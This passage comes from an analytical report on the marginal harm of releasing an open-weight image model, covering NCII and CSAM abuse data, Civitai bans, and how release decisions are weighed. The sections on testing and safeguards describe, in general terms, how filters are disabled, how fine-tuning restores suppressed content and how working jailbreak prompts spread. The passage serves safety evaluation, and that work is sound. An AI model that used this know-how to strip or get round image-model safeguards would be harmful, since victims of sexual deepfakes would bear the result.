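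The increase in uploads after Flux's release is the best available evidence that a single release can add to abuse rather than just replace older tools, but it is weaker than it looks. Uploads were already rising before Flux. Add-on files made for Stable Diffusion also do not work with Flux, so hobbyists who switched had to make new files for the same actresses, and each file counts as a new model. Researchers could test this by counting how many of the people depicted after August 2024 had never appeared in an earlier model. A large number would suggest that Flux added victims rather than just leading hobbyists to remake old files.

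### Stable Diffusion 2.x

Stability AI ran something like an experiment in the opposite direction when it filtered adult content out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, published in November 2022, three months after the first public release. It appears to have reversed this with SDXL in July 2023. Kamachee and colleagues counted each generation's derivatives on Civitai and reported the ratio of sexual to other models, so the number of other models can be calculated.

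| Generation | Models tagged as sexual | Ratio of sexual to other models | Other models (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | 0.49 | About 75,700 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 186 | 0.20 | About 930 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 | About 27,600 |

Users made about 200 times as many sexual models from 1.x as from 2.x, but they also made about 80 times as many other models. If 2.x had been just as unpopular but had kept the 1.x ratio of sexual models to others, it would have had about 460 sexual models instead of 186. Most of the gap therefore exists because hardly anyone adapted 2.x for anything.

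The filtering may have caused that unpopularity. Kamachee and colleagues quote Reddit users who called 2.0 poor for celebrities, artists and sexual content, and one who said people had abandoned it because it could not produce sexual content. If the hobbyists who wanted sexual images also wrote the software and tutorials, other users may have followed them back to 1.x. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes to the model's design and the community's preferences could also have contributed.

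None of this shows that abuse fell. The weights of 1.x were still on thousands of computers, and people who disliked 2.x could keep using them. Civitai's data can't show whether abuse fell, because the site opened in the same month that 2.0 came out and so has no earlier figures. SDXL's release is a better test. If monthly uploads of sexual models for 1.x fell after July 2023 by as much as those for SDXL rose, users were substituting one for the other. If the combined total rose above its earlier trend, SDXL probably added something. Kamachee and colleagues published totals rather than monthly counts, but someone should be able to work out the monthly counts from the upload dates.

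The comparison supports the narrower conclusion that people made very little sexual content with a filtered model while an unfiltered one was available. Suppose filtering reduced the cases made with Model M by 95%, from 20,000 a year to 1,000. At a substitution rate of 90%, most of the perpetrators behind the other 19,000 cases would go back to older tools, so the filter would prevent only about 1,900 cases. That is still nearly all of the harm M would have added.

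### Civitai's ban on models of real people

In May 2025, Civitai announced it would remove all models designed to depict real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported that the company blamed pressure from payment processors and new legislation. The article predicted that the ban would hamper the making of non-consensual pornography "at least temporarily". Unlike the other events described here, the ban removed tools that people were already using.

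Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models, according to 404 Media. Users began organising an archive before the ban took effect, and a short grace period for uploaders helped them. They moved about 5,000 models to Hugging Face, roughly one in ten of those deleted, but this does not mean that the supply fell by 90%, because they probably saved the most popular models first. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, also point out that the ban did not affect copies that people had already downloaded. According to Kamachee and colleagues, some of the models stayed on Hugging Face for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

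The archive was nonetheless harder to use than Civitai had been. The uploaders gave the files generic names, so searching Hugging Face for an actress would not find them, and only people who knew about a separate index could identify them. Committed hobbyists lost very little, but curious visitors would no longer come across such models while browsing.

Announcing a ban also did not ensure that Civitai enforced it. In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) studied 4,847 requests for paid work posted on the site between October 2023 and January 2025. They identified 323 requests for pictures or models of real people. Of these, 24 were sexual, although Civitai already prohibited sexual depictions of real people, and ten of the 24 lacked Civitai's warning notice. Both sexual and non-sexual requests for depictions of real people still seemed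 to be on the site after Civitai tightened its policy in 2025. They call for a study that follows the requests over time to find out whether the ban changed behaviour.

Such a study could not easily isolate the effect of the ban, because several other things happened within four weeks. On 28 April, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish synthetic NCII and requires platforms to remove it on request. MrDeepfakes, a large site for sexual deepfakes, closed on 5 May after losing a key service provider, according to NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025). The Act became law on 19 May. Four days later, Civitai stopped taking credit cards, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*, so users could no longer buy the currency they spend on making pictures there. Any fall in activity on Civitai that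 month could be due to the loss of card payments.

Even a clean result would cover only part of the abuse, because most of the deleted models depicted celebrities and internet personalities. The ban may have had almost no effect on private victims, whatever its effect on Civitai.

### What a convincing study would need

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, come closest to a proper test of what happens when one source disappears. They treated the House vote and the closure of MrDeepfakes as a single event and tracked three other sites that host synthetic NCII over the 48 weeks from November 2024 to September 2025. To estimate how each site's section for fakes would have developed without the event, they built a "synthetic control", a mix of the site's other pornographic sections, weighted to match the path of the section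 for fakes before the event.

The number of posts did not fall. On one site, the section for fakes averaged 737 more posts a week than the mix predicted. On 4chan, a board for sexual requests averaged 3,294 more. The third site had 103 more posts a week tagged as AI-generated, but no significant change in those tagged as fakes. To check whether chance could explain the results, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro repeated the calculation for every other section as if the event had affected that one instead. On the first site, the section for fakes departed further from its prediction than any of the 26 others, which would happen by chance about 4% of the time. 4chan had only ten usable boards, so the same result there would happen by chance 10% of the time.

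Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the activity mostly moved from one place to another, but their own figures leave room for doubt. MrDeepfakes had accumulated 48,734 posts over seven years, or about 134 a week. The first site alone gained more than five times as many, so former MrDeepfakes users can hardly account for most of the rise unless MrDeepfakes had become far busier towards its end. The growth on the first site also began in mid-March, well before the vote. A better image or video generator could have produced the same pattern, since it would have increased the number of fakes without affecting the ordinary pornography sections used for comparison. The study is good evidence that the closure and the new law did not suppress abuse on these sites, but weaker evidence that they caused the increase.

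Researchers studying a model release could borrow the design or use a simpler one, difference-in-differences, which compares the change in something the release should affect with the change in something it should not. Suppose a helpline receives 1,000 reports a month about fake pictures before a release and 1,150 afterwards, while reports about real pictures rise from 2,000 to 2,200. If both kinds of report would otherwise have grown by the same percentage, the helpline should have received 1,100 reports about fakes, and the release added 50. If both would have grown by the same number, it should have received 1,200, and the release appears to have prevented 50. The researchers would have to choose between these assumptions in advance, using several years of earlier figures.

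They would also need an outcome that counts people rather than posts, a period without other large shocks, and a comparison group that the release does not affect. The comparison group is the hardest to find because published weights are available everywhere on the same day, so no country can serve as an untreated group. A developer could help by first offering M as a hosted service, then publishing the weights on a date announced to researchers beforehand. This would at least separate the effect of publishing the weights from the effect of the model itself.

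Surveys are too imprecise to detect the effect of one release. In M's country, 2,000 more victims would raise the yearly rate from 0.400% to 0.404% of adults. Researchers would need two surveys of about 39 million people each, in a country of 50 million adults, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance. Even 6,000 more victims would require more than four million people in each survey. The lack of a visible change in abuse rates after a release is therefore not evidence that the release did no harm.

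Researchers could learn more about substitution by asking perpetrators which other tools they had tried and what they did when a favourite tool stopped working. Testers could also compare M with the best existing open models. If M is no more realistic, no easier to use and no cheaper to run, a high substitution rate is plausible. If M is the first open model to edit photographs convincingly on a home computer, perpetrators would have no equivalent tool without it, and the developer should use a much lower rate.

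### The argument that existing tools make restraint pointless

Many developers would say that the tools are already out, so holding back one more model achieves nothing. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) gives a version of it, stating that an open model adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities already cheap and accessible elsewhere. It adds that comparing a model with what is already available on the day of release does not settle how much harm may follow, because people can train the model further. It also states that most evaluations still fail to make this comparison systematically.

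If every perpetrator has an equally good tool, M adds no victims, and to that extent the argument is sound. But restraint is pointless only if the substitution rate is practically 100% and M's pictures are no worse than those from other tools, and nobody has shown either. At a substitution rate of 90%, restraint would still spare 2,000 people a year. The argument also weakens the case for release, because a model that gives abusers nothing new may give artists and researchers little that is new either. A developer who discounts the harm for substitution has to discount the benefits in the same way.

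Kamachee and colleagues reply that small obstacles prevent a good deal of abuse, because many perpetrators are unskilled teenagers who will not go to much trouble. This seems right about access to nudification apps. It applies less directly to model weights, because app operators download those, and an operator with paying customers will go to a lot of trouble. Withholding M would deter teenagers only if it made the apps worse, scarcer or more expensive than they would be if M were released.

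People without the skills to make these images can also ask others for help. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan board and found that 86% asked for synthetic NCII, mostly of private individuals described as girlfriends, wives, colleagues and classmates. Volunteers made the pictures, often for free. People who ask need to find a volunteer, but one volunteer with a good model can serve many of them. On Civitai, the most active fifth of the people requesting deepfakes posted 56% of the requests. Obstacles probably do little to stop such persistent users. They may stop many people who would have tried once out of curiosity, but those people leave few traces on the forums that researchers study.

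Kamachee and colleagues also argue that early choices shape what comes later. The first widely used model attracts the tutorials, add-ons and software that make it convenient, and people keep using it after better ones appear. Stable Diffusion 1.x fits this description well, and so does its training data. LAION published the LAION-5B collection in March 2022 and removed the known CSAM only in August 2024, after developers had trained many models on the dataset. This is a strong argument for caution with the first open model of a new kind, but a weaker one for the tenth model of a familiar kind, because the habits and software already exist. M's developer would have to decide which case applies to M, whose ability to edit photographs may be newer than its ability to generate them.

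### How far the piracy analogy goes

Kamachee and colleagues cite digital piracy as evidence that obstacles work even when determined people can get around them. They point to research by Smith, which found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, and by Danaher, which found that people bought more legally when search engines ranked pirate sites lower. Pirated films remained available throughout, but fewer people bothered to look for them.

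The analogy to piracy fits in one respect, since both activities attract many casual users who take whatever is easiest. But someone who cannot find a pirated film can pay a few dollars for the same film, while a man who wants a fake nude of a colleague has no lawful way to get one. He might settle for pornography with consenting performers, but nobody has measured how often that happens. The research also measured legal sales, which can rise by 11% without an equal fall in piracy.

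More importantly, the search engines made a whole category of sites harder to find. A developer that withholds M removes one possible tool but leaves the others as easy to find as before, which is more like persuading one person not to open a pirate site. The piracy research therefore supports action by search engines, app stores and distribution platforms much more strongly than restraint by a single developer.

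Danaher and Smith, with Zeng, also studied a case that resembles this abuse more closely: the 2018 closure of two large websites for sex advertisements, shortly after the US Congress passed laws against online sex trafficking. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro report that the study found no apparent effect on prostitution arrests or violence against women, and that within months advertisements and visitors had increased on foreign sites beyond the reach of American law. People who trade on such sites and operators of nudification tools have strong reasons to find a replacement, while the casual users in the piracy studies have weak ones. M's substitution rate would depend on how many of its 20,000 cases came from strongly motivated people and how many from casual users, so neither precedent can supply it.

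### Small additions to a rising baseline

Small increases in harm from successive releases can add up to a large one, even if each developer estimates its own contribution correctly. Suppose M raises the yearly number of victims by 1%, from 200,000 to 202,000, and each later model adds another 1% to the new total. After 20 such releases, there would be about 244,000 victims a year. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review, warns that layering minor marginal risks in this way could lead to the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology.

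*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic and notes that companies don't share a baseline. Some compare a new model with an earlier state of the world, some with their own previous model and some with their competitors' models. The paper also mentions a European transport rule that a new system must introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. The rule works for trains because a new train usually replaces an old one. But the weights of older open models remain in circulation after a new release, so M could be exactly as risky as Flux and still add to the total risk.

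Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose M and four almost identical models from other companies are ready at the same time. The first one released will add 2,000 victims a year, and the other four will add none. If each company expects the others to release their models, each correctly calculates that its own release adds no victims. All five release their models, and no company's assessment counts the 2,000 additional victims a year. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes the same problem, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

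*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls comparisons with earlier open releases a "slippery slope" and proposes that developers should not use them when deciding whether to release a model openly. This rule goes too far for a single decision, because it would count all 20,000 of M's cases against releasing it, although withholding M would prevent only 2,000. The rule makes more sense for a regulator, or for several companies acting together, because they can influence the whole series of releases.

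The developer of M could therefore estimate the added victims against two baselines. The first is the tools available on the day of release, which is the right comparison for a company acting alone. The second is the tools available on a fixed earlier date, such as January 2025, so that the estimate also includes the victims added by every open model released since then. If the second estimate is much larger than the first, the industry has a problem that no company can solve by itself, and M's developer has a reason to seek an agreement with its competitors before publishing.

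If the developer correctly predicts that a rival will publish an equivalent model in six months, M's release adds about 1,000 victims in total instead of 2,000 every year. But every competitor can make the same prediction about M. The developer should rely on the prediction only with firm evidence, such as a rival's announced release date, and should recalculate if that date passes.

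## Testing a model and its safeguards before release

The 20,000 yearly cases assumed for Model M depend partly on how readily it makes sexual images of real people. The developer can test this while it still has the only copy. Testers send the model requests, called prompts, that it should not fulfil, and check the images it returns. The violative rate is the share of these prompts that produce prohibited content.

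### What a violative rate measures

Testers first have to decide whether to test the model with its safety filters on or off. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared seven image models with all external safety mechanisms switched off, so that the results reflected the models themselves. A company that will host its model without releasing the weights can reasonably test it with the filters on, but the developer of M needs results with them off, because people who download the weights can run the model without filters.

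A model's measured rate of unsafe images also depends heavily on the test prompts. For *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained a series of image models and tested each with 10,000 prompts. One model produced unsafe images for 18.3% of the prompts meant to elicit them, but for only 1.2% of ordinary prompts. Because 90% of the test prompts were meant to elicit unsafe images, the overall rate was 16.6%. With equal numbers of each kind, it would have been under 10%.

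The choice of judge affects the measured unsafe rate about as much as the choice of prompts. When Friedrich and colleagues had four automated classifiers check the same model's pictures, the unsafe rate ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Open Models, Open Risks*, found that automated judges substantially overestimate practical risk, because some of the pictures they flag stray from the request or contain obvious errors. Violative rates from two reports are therefore comparable only if the testers used the same prompts and the same judges.

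Even a correct violation rate counts crude and convincing images equally. A developer who wants to estimate harm to victims needs to know how many of the violations would fool a colleague or an employer. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), people rated 30.9% of the harmful images from FLUX.1-dev, an earlier model from Black Forest Labs, as clearly realistic. Those images included gore and hateful content, so the share for synthetic NCII could be quite different.

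### Black Forest Labs' test of FLUX.2

Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes how the company commissioned Cinder, an outside firm, to test each of the five open-weight models in its FLUX.2 family for synthetic NCII and CSAM before release. Some of the roughly 3,800 prompts asked for a picture from a written description, and others asked the model to alter uploaded pictures. People labelled the results, judging potential NCII by whether a picture showed someone undressed and whether that person was still identifiable.

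Cinder ran the same evaluation on popular open models from other companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Black Forest Labs reports that its own five models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities. Cinder also tested unfinished versions of FLUX.2, which let Black Forest Labs measure the effect of its post-training, the extra training it used to suppress prohibited content. Post-training reduced vulnerabilities by 77% to 98%. The smallest models, which the company expects people to run most on their own machines, had the fewest vulnerabilities.

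Black Forest Labs gives the rates only relative to the worst model in the test, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0. If Hunyuan produced prohibited content for 80% of the prompts, a model with a tenth of its rate would do so for 8%, or about 300 of the 3,800. If Hunyuan's rate was 5%, the better model would do so for only 19 prompts. The range of reductions is also wider than it looks, because a 77% reduction leaves 23 of every 100 vulnerabilities and a 98% reduction leaves two.

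The comparison combines results for adult and child material, and for pictures made from text and altered photographs. M's developer would want separate results for each, since a perpetrator who targets a private individual usually starts from a photograph. Some rival models could only make pictures from text or only alter photographs, and Cinder tested those on that task alone, so the test was not quite the same for every model.

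Black Forest Labs chose Cinder as the tester, set the task and published the results, and it had an obvious interest in a good score. The arrangement did give Cinder access to unfinished versions that no outsider could have examined. Outsiders can still check the main comparison with their own prompts, because the weights of all the released models are public. Bouchaud and Semenzin independently checked image-editing models on Hugging Face, but they sent each model only one plain request and did not try to evade its safeguards. Their check could therefore identify models with almost no protection but could not rank the others.

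Black Forest Labs acknowledges the most important gap, which is that its evaluation "could not directly measure robustness to adversarial modification". Nobody tested whether the safeguards would survive further training by someone who wanted to remove them. The company expects the safeguards to increase the skill, data and computing power that such a person needs. It may well be right, but this is a prediction about the risk that most distinguishes open weights from a hosted service.

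### How well safeguards last once the weights are public

Licences are the easiest safeguard to ignore. Black Forest Labs publishes its most capable open models under licences that forbid unlawful use and require filters. It released two of its smaller models under Apache 2.0, a common software licence that puts no limits on use. A licence can help a developer act against a business or website that misuses a model, but it does little to stop an anonymous person at home.

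External filters, which check prompts or finished pictures, work well for operators who want them. Black Forest Labs states that standard filtering could remove nearly all the vulnerabilities left in FLUX.2. However, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, describe such filters as trivial to disable for anyone with the weights. Bouchaud and Semenzin found that many operators on Hugging Face never install them, and the owner of a nudification tool has no reason to install one.

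Post-training produced the large reductions in FLUX.2, and because it changes the weights themselves, a user cannot simply switch it off. But a suppressed concept may still be present in the model. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which nudity that developers thought they had removed could return when a model edited pictures. Good test results on written prompts therefore don't guarantee that the suppression will hold when the model edits photos.

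A developer can instead filter the training data to try to prevent the model from learning the content at all. Friedrich and colleagues tested this by training the same model on datasets in which the share of unsafe images ranged from 0% to 9.6%. When given prompts meant to draw out unsafe images, the model produced them 28.2% of the time if 5% of its training images were unsafe, and 18.3% of the time if none were. Filtering thus cut the rate by about a third without measurably reducing picture quality. It reduced nudity and sexual content more than any other category.

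A stricter filter that removed every image flagged by any of the four classifiers lowered the overall rate only from 16.6% to 13.6%. The models could apparently assemble unsafe pictures from parts they had learned in safe ones. Replacing the component that interprets prompts with one trained to avoid unsafe meanings reduced the rate more, to 9.6%. These figures cover nine categories, from hate to disasters, but the researchers did not test for NCII.

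The benefit of filtering was also fragile. When Friedrich and colleagues further trained the models on a small set of attractive, entirely safe pictures, the filtered model's unsafe rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. It remained safer than the models trained on unsafe data but lost much of its advantage, even though nobody was trying to undo the safeguard. The researchers suggest that the extra training made the models more capable and realistic in general. Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, which has a commercial interest in this subject, but the result is unfavorable to developers who rely on filtering.

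In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) removed pictures of children from training data to see whether the resulting models could still combine a child with something else. Their harmless stand-in for CSAM was a child wearing glasses. The best of more than 20 detection methods found 94% of the pictures of children, which would leave millions in a dataset of billions. It also wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without children.

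People judged the pictures that the filtered models made. At most 12 attempts were enough for a 95% chance of getting a child with glasses, though the children looked several years older than those from unfiltered models. After further training on pictures of children, the filtered models needed at most one more attempt than unfiltered ones. The filter also gave one model more trouble drawing playgrounds and made the mothers in its pictures look older.

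Creţu and colleagues tested whether a perfect filter would do better by using a Pokémon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained. The model could not draw the character on request. After a little further training, 87 of 100 pictures showed the character wearing glasses, as requested. They conclude that filtering offers "no protection to open-weight models".

That conclusion is right for people who can retrain a model or download a retrained version. It is too strong for people who use the original weights, because the filter did force them to make more attempts. The main experiment also left glasses in the training data, whereas a developer can remove sexual pictures as well as pictures of children. The model would then lack part of the prohibited combination even if some pictures of children remained. But the Pokémon result suggests that a determined person could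 put the missing part back.

Casper and colleagues report that removing a whole field of technical knowledge from a language model seems to last better than removing simple tendencies such as toxicity. Nudity is probably easier to relearn from pictures than virology is from text, so the more encouraging results for technical knowledge may not carry over to M.

Casper and colleagues write that enough further training can undo any known safeguard, so developers can only hope to make removal difficult. Creţu and colleagues propose that removing a safeguard from an open-weight model should take about as much effort as training a new model. The filtered models in their experiments fell far short of that standard.

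Many people who modify models leave some of the protection in place, perhaps because they have no interest in removing it. Han and colleagues tested over 200 image models from Hugging Face and found that many derivatives kept a fair degree of safety even without added safeguards. Others were high-risk, including some that had looked harmless before testing. The average result is reassuring about ordinary users but not about abusers, who can choose the least safe model.

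### Why a tenth of the rate is not a tenth of the victims

Someone who fails once can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

This example assumes M would produce a usable fake on 20% of attempts without safeguards and on 2% with them. A perpetrator would then need 14 attempts without safeguards, or 149 with them, for a 95% chance of getting at least one usable fake. If each picture takes ten seconds, 149 attempts take about 25 minutes. That might deter a bored teenager but probably not a man obsessed with a former girlfriend.

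If half of M's would-be perpetrators stop after five attempts and the other half after 100, the safeguards cut the success rate from 67% to 10% in the first group, but only from almost 100% to 87% in the second. Overall success falls from 84% to 48%, so the number of cases falls by about 42% rather than 90%.

Derivative models weaken the effect further. If half of the 20,000 cases involved derivatives with the safeguards removed, or nudification tools built on them, those 10,000 cases would remain. The last column of the table applies the earlier assumption that 90% of the abuse committed with M would otherwise happen with another tool.

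| Version of M | Cases with M a year | Added victims a year |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Tenfold lower rate, if cases fell in proportion | 2,000 | 200 |
| Tenfold lower rate, with repeated attempts | 11,500 | 1,150 |
| The same, with half of the cases from derivatives without safeguards | 15,800 | 1,580 |

On these assumptions, the safeguards would prevent about 4,200 cases a year with M, but in about 3,800 of them the perpetrator would succeed with a weaker model or another tool. The safeguards would therefore spare about 420 people a year, compared with 1,800 if cases fell in proportion to the rate. The same reasoning applies to FLUX.2. If its rivals are ten times easier to misuse, abusers have good reason to use them instead. Black Forest Labs' comparison is therefore better evidence that its own release added little abuse than that total abuse fell.

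Safeguards can also be more effective than the rate indicates. Operators of nudification tools may not bother with a model that needs extra work when another is ready to use, and hobbyists largely abandoned the filtered Stable Diffusion 2.x. If users avoided M in the same way, its cases could fall by far more than 90%, though most of the perpetrators would still have other tools.

Attempts to get past a model's safeguards are not really independent. A 2% success rate could mean that every prompt works one time in 50, or that one prompt in 50 works every time and the rest never do. In the second case, whoever finds a working prompt can share it, and everyone who uses it will succeed on the first attempt. The average is the same in both cases, so testers should repeat each prompt several times and report how the safeguard failures are distributed across prompts.

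### Testing for material that is illegal to make

Testers can measure a violative rate for synthetic NCII with consenting adults, or with AI-generated faces as Bouchaud and Semenzin did. Neither approach shows how readily a model depicts celebrities whose faces it learned in training. Testers often cannot measure a rate for CSAM. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, point out that in several jurisdictions, including the United States, even an unsuccessful attempt to generate it is illegal, whatever the purpose. Britain has enacted the defence for authorised testers that Hanson proposed, but Mai and colleagues report that it is not yet in operation. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, call the restrictions on access to such material ethical and necessary, but acknowledge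 that they complicate work on safeguards.

Black Forest Labs reports that labellers classified some outputs as potential CSAM, but does not describe the legal arrangements. Three months later, Friedrich and colleagues wrote that they could not legally train or evaluate models on CSAM or NCII. Both accounts can be accurate because the law differs between countries and between kinds of test. But another company repeating Cinder's work would need to know what made it lawful.

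Most researchers use proxies, such as the child wearing glasses. Others study adult nudity and ordinary pictures of children separately. Mai and colleagues warn that results may not transfer, because a model may represent the real material differently and offenders may adapt the model in ways the proxy doesn't cover. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that CSAM is more complex than their stand-in, so a model that can produce one may be unable to produce the other. Proxy results are therefore weak evidence that a model is safe or unsafe until an authorised organisation can repeat the test on the real material.

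Suriyakumar and colleagues test LoRAs without generating any pictures. Their method runs random noise through a model with a LoRA attached and records the model's internal activity. A classifier then compares this activity with that of LoRAs whose purpose is already known. They trained 1,000 LoRAs on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography, and gained access through authorised organisations to LoRAs made for CSAM. They report that the method reliably separated harmful LoRAs from harmless ones.

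This method is promising for distribution platforms, which could screen uploads without breaking the law or exposing staff to the material. It is less useful for M's developer, because it detects LoRAs trained directly on prohibited material and does not measure what a general-purpose model can produce by combining things it learned separately. To test M, the developer would have to rely on proxies, checks of the training data and, where the law allows, authorised testers.

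### What a usable test report contains

A report on Model M would help with the release decision if it contained the following:

- **Actual counts.** The report should give the number of prompts and violations for each kind of abuse, with written descriptions and photo editing kept apart. Small groups of prompts can give false comfort. If testers try 950 independent prompts of one kind and find no violation, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, and a perpetrator who made 950 attempts at that rate would have a 95% chance of success.
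- **Repeated attempts.** Testers should state how many attempts a success typically took, and whether the failures came from a few prompts or were spread across many.
- **Quality of the fakes.** People should judge how many violations are realistic and show an identifiable person. The report should also cover similar but harmless requests, since a low violative rate can reflect a model that draws people badly.
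- **Tests of the weights as outsiders would have them.** This means results with the filters on, with them off, and after further training, both innocent and deliberate. The report should describe the cost and skill involved in broad terms.
- **A comparison with named rivals.** The same testers should run the same prompts on the best open models available that month and publish absolute rates for all of them.
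- **Limits on CSAM testing.** The report should name the proxies, the legal basis for the work and the risks that nobody tested.
- **Independence.** Readers need to know who paid, who chose the prompts, whether the testers were free to publish, and what the developer changed because of the results.

The public version of the report should leave out the prompts that worked and the details of how testers removed safeguards. Mai and colleagues note that this field has no organisations like those in computer security that receive reports of flaws and coordinate repairs. The developer would therefore have to arrange for vetted outsiders to see the full report before release, while it can still fix what they find.

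## The benefits of open release and the case its advocates make

Model M's developer can test how easily people could misuse the weights, but it also has to estimate what everyone else would gain from them. Much of an image generator's value doesn't depend on whether its weights are public. A bakery that wants pictures for its menu can get them from a hosted version of M, so those pictures are not a reason to release the weights. A benefit counts towards open release only if a hosted version could not provide it, or would provide it at a higher price or on worse terms.

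*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) makes a similar distinction in a mathematical model of the market. It defines openness as whatever lowers other firms' cost of adapting a model, not as transparency. That definition suits M because many of the benefits advocates claim come from people adapting the model or running it on their own terms.

### What the weights add

Researchers have the clearest need for weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* describes them as essential for several kinds of research on safety, security and the inner workings of models. It also says that companies regularly retire hosted models, which prevents other researchers from repeating an experiment. For example, OpenAI used GPT Image 2 in ChatGPT only from April to September 2026, according to Moda's *AI image models, tested*. Research on image abuse has needed weights too, since Suriyakumar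 and colleagues could not have recorded a model's internal activity through an ordinary hosted service. Part of this benefit is circular, though, because open release helped to create the problem being studied.

Weights also leave many questions unanswered. Finding out whether a model learned from abuse images, for example, requires its training data. For FLUX.2 [dev], the largest open model in the FLUX.2 family, the European Open Source AI Index found no list of data sources, no training code and no scientific paper. Such gaps are increasingly common. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), a study of the history of Hugging Face downloads, found that models with available training data accounted for 79% of downloads up to 2022 but only about 40% in 2025. M's developer could also give the weights privately to vetted researchers, which would preserve much of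 the research benefit but exclude critics whom the company would rather not help.

Private use is harder to provide without open release. A hospital or a bank may be unable to send its pictures to another company, even one that promises to delete them. The economist Frank Nagle told Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, that with an open model "your data's never leaving your servers". Few buyers of AI services can take advantage of this, because they need specialised chips, trained staff and monitoring. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) calls those who can turn weights into a working service an "important but small subset". Small image models are much less demanding. According to the University of Virginia's *image generation guide*, the FLUX.2 [klein] models take under a second per picture on consumer graphics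 cards.

Open weights also give artists more control. An illustrator can train a LoRA on her own drawings and combine it with other people's add-ons without asking the developer's permission. Longpre and colleagues write that communities formed around libraries of artistic styles after Stable Diffusion's release. Counting only downloads of models less than a year old, one such library accounts for 2.8% of all downloads in their data, not far below OpenAI's 3.6%. Kamachee and colleagues report that Civitai users trained 446,000 LoRAs on the site in 2024. Based on their counts, about two-thirds of Civitai's derivatives of Stable Diffusion 1.x and 59% of its derivatives of SDXL had no sexual tag. A hosted service could let artists upload drawings for further training and check the uploads, but it would decide which styles and subjects to allow.

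Finally, open weights disperse power. A developer that hosts its model decides alone what pictures the public may make with it, whereas people who download a model can set different limits. A start-up can also build on a model that it could not afford to train. Longpre and colleagues found that companies' share of downloads fell from 69% in the period up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while individual users' share rose from 17% to 39%. But concentration began to rise again in 2025 as a few Chinese developers grew. Power over image models is also less dispersed than it looks, because thousands of people adapt them but very few organisations train them. Black Forest Labs describes itself as the only European or American company releasing leading open models for visual generation.

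### Downloads and prices

Black Forest Labs credits its founders with three of the four most popular open models on Hugging Face and over 400 million downloads. Longpre and colleagues counted 2.2 billion downloads of models of all kinds between June 2020 and August 2025. The company probably used Hugging Face's public counter, which includes repeated automatic downloads, whereas Longpre and colleagues counted each user at most once a day. The founders worked on Stable Diffusion before they started the company, so the company's total probably includes models that abusers used heavily.

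Image generators made up 23% of downloads among the most popular models in 2025. This is good evidence of demand, but Longpre and colleagues call downloads at best a proxy for use. Download counts also don't show whether the user is an illustrator or a man making fake images of his coworkers.

Prices are easier to interpret. The table gives list prices per image from Moda, IMG.LY (in *GenAI Benchmarks*) and Modular, all of which sell software or hosting.

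| Model | Weights | Price per picture | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 [dev] | Open | $0.009 to $0.012 | Modular |
| Qwen-Image (Alibaba) | Open | $0.020 | IMG.LY |
| Grok Imagine, 2025 version (xAI) | Closed | $0.020 | Moda |
| FLUX.2 [pro] | Closed | $0.030 | IMG.LY |
| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst (OpenAI) | Closed | $0.053 | Moda |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | Closed | $0.067 | Moda |
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | Closed | $0.134 | Modular |

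Modular advertises Google's Nano Banana Pro as 15 times as expensive as its own FLUX.2 service, but Google's model may cost more because it is larger or better. The cheapest closed model in the table costs the same as Alibaba's open one. The two FLUX.2 models are a fairer comparison because they come from one company, although they are not identical. Their prices differ by about two cents a picture. Competition between hosts accounts for some of the saving. Three services for the same FLUX.2 [dev] weights charge from 0.9 to 1.2 cents a picture, and rival hosts can offer a model only if its weights are open or its developer licenses it to them.

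Black Forest Labs published the open weights of FLUX.2 [dev] under a non-commercial licence, and Modular's price includes a fee for a commercial licence. Such restrictions can reduce the benefits of release more than the harm, because honest businesses pay the fee or choose another model, while anonymous abusers ignore the licence.

### Estimates borrowed from software and text models

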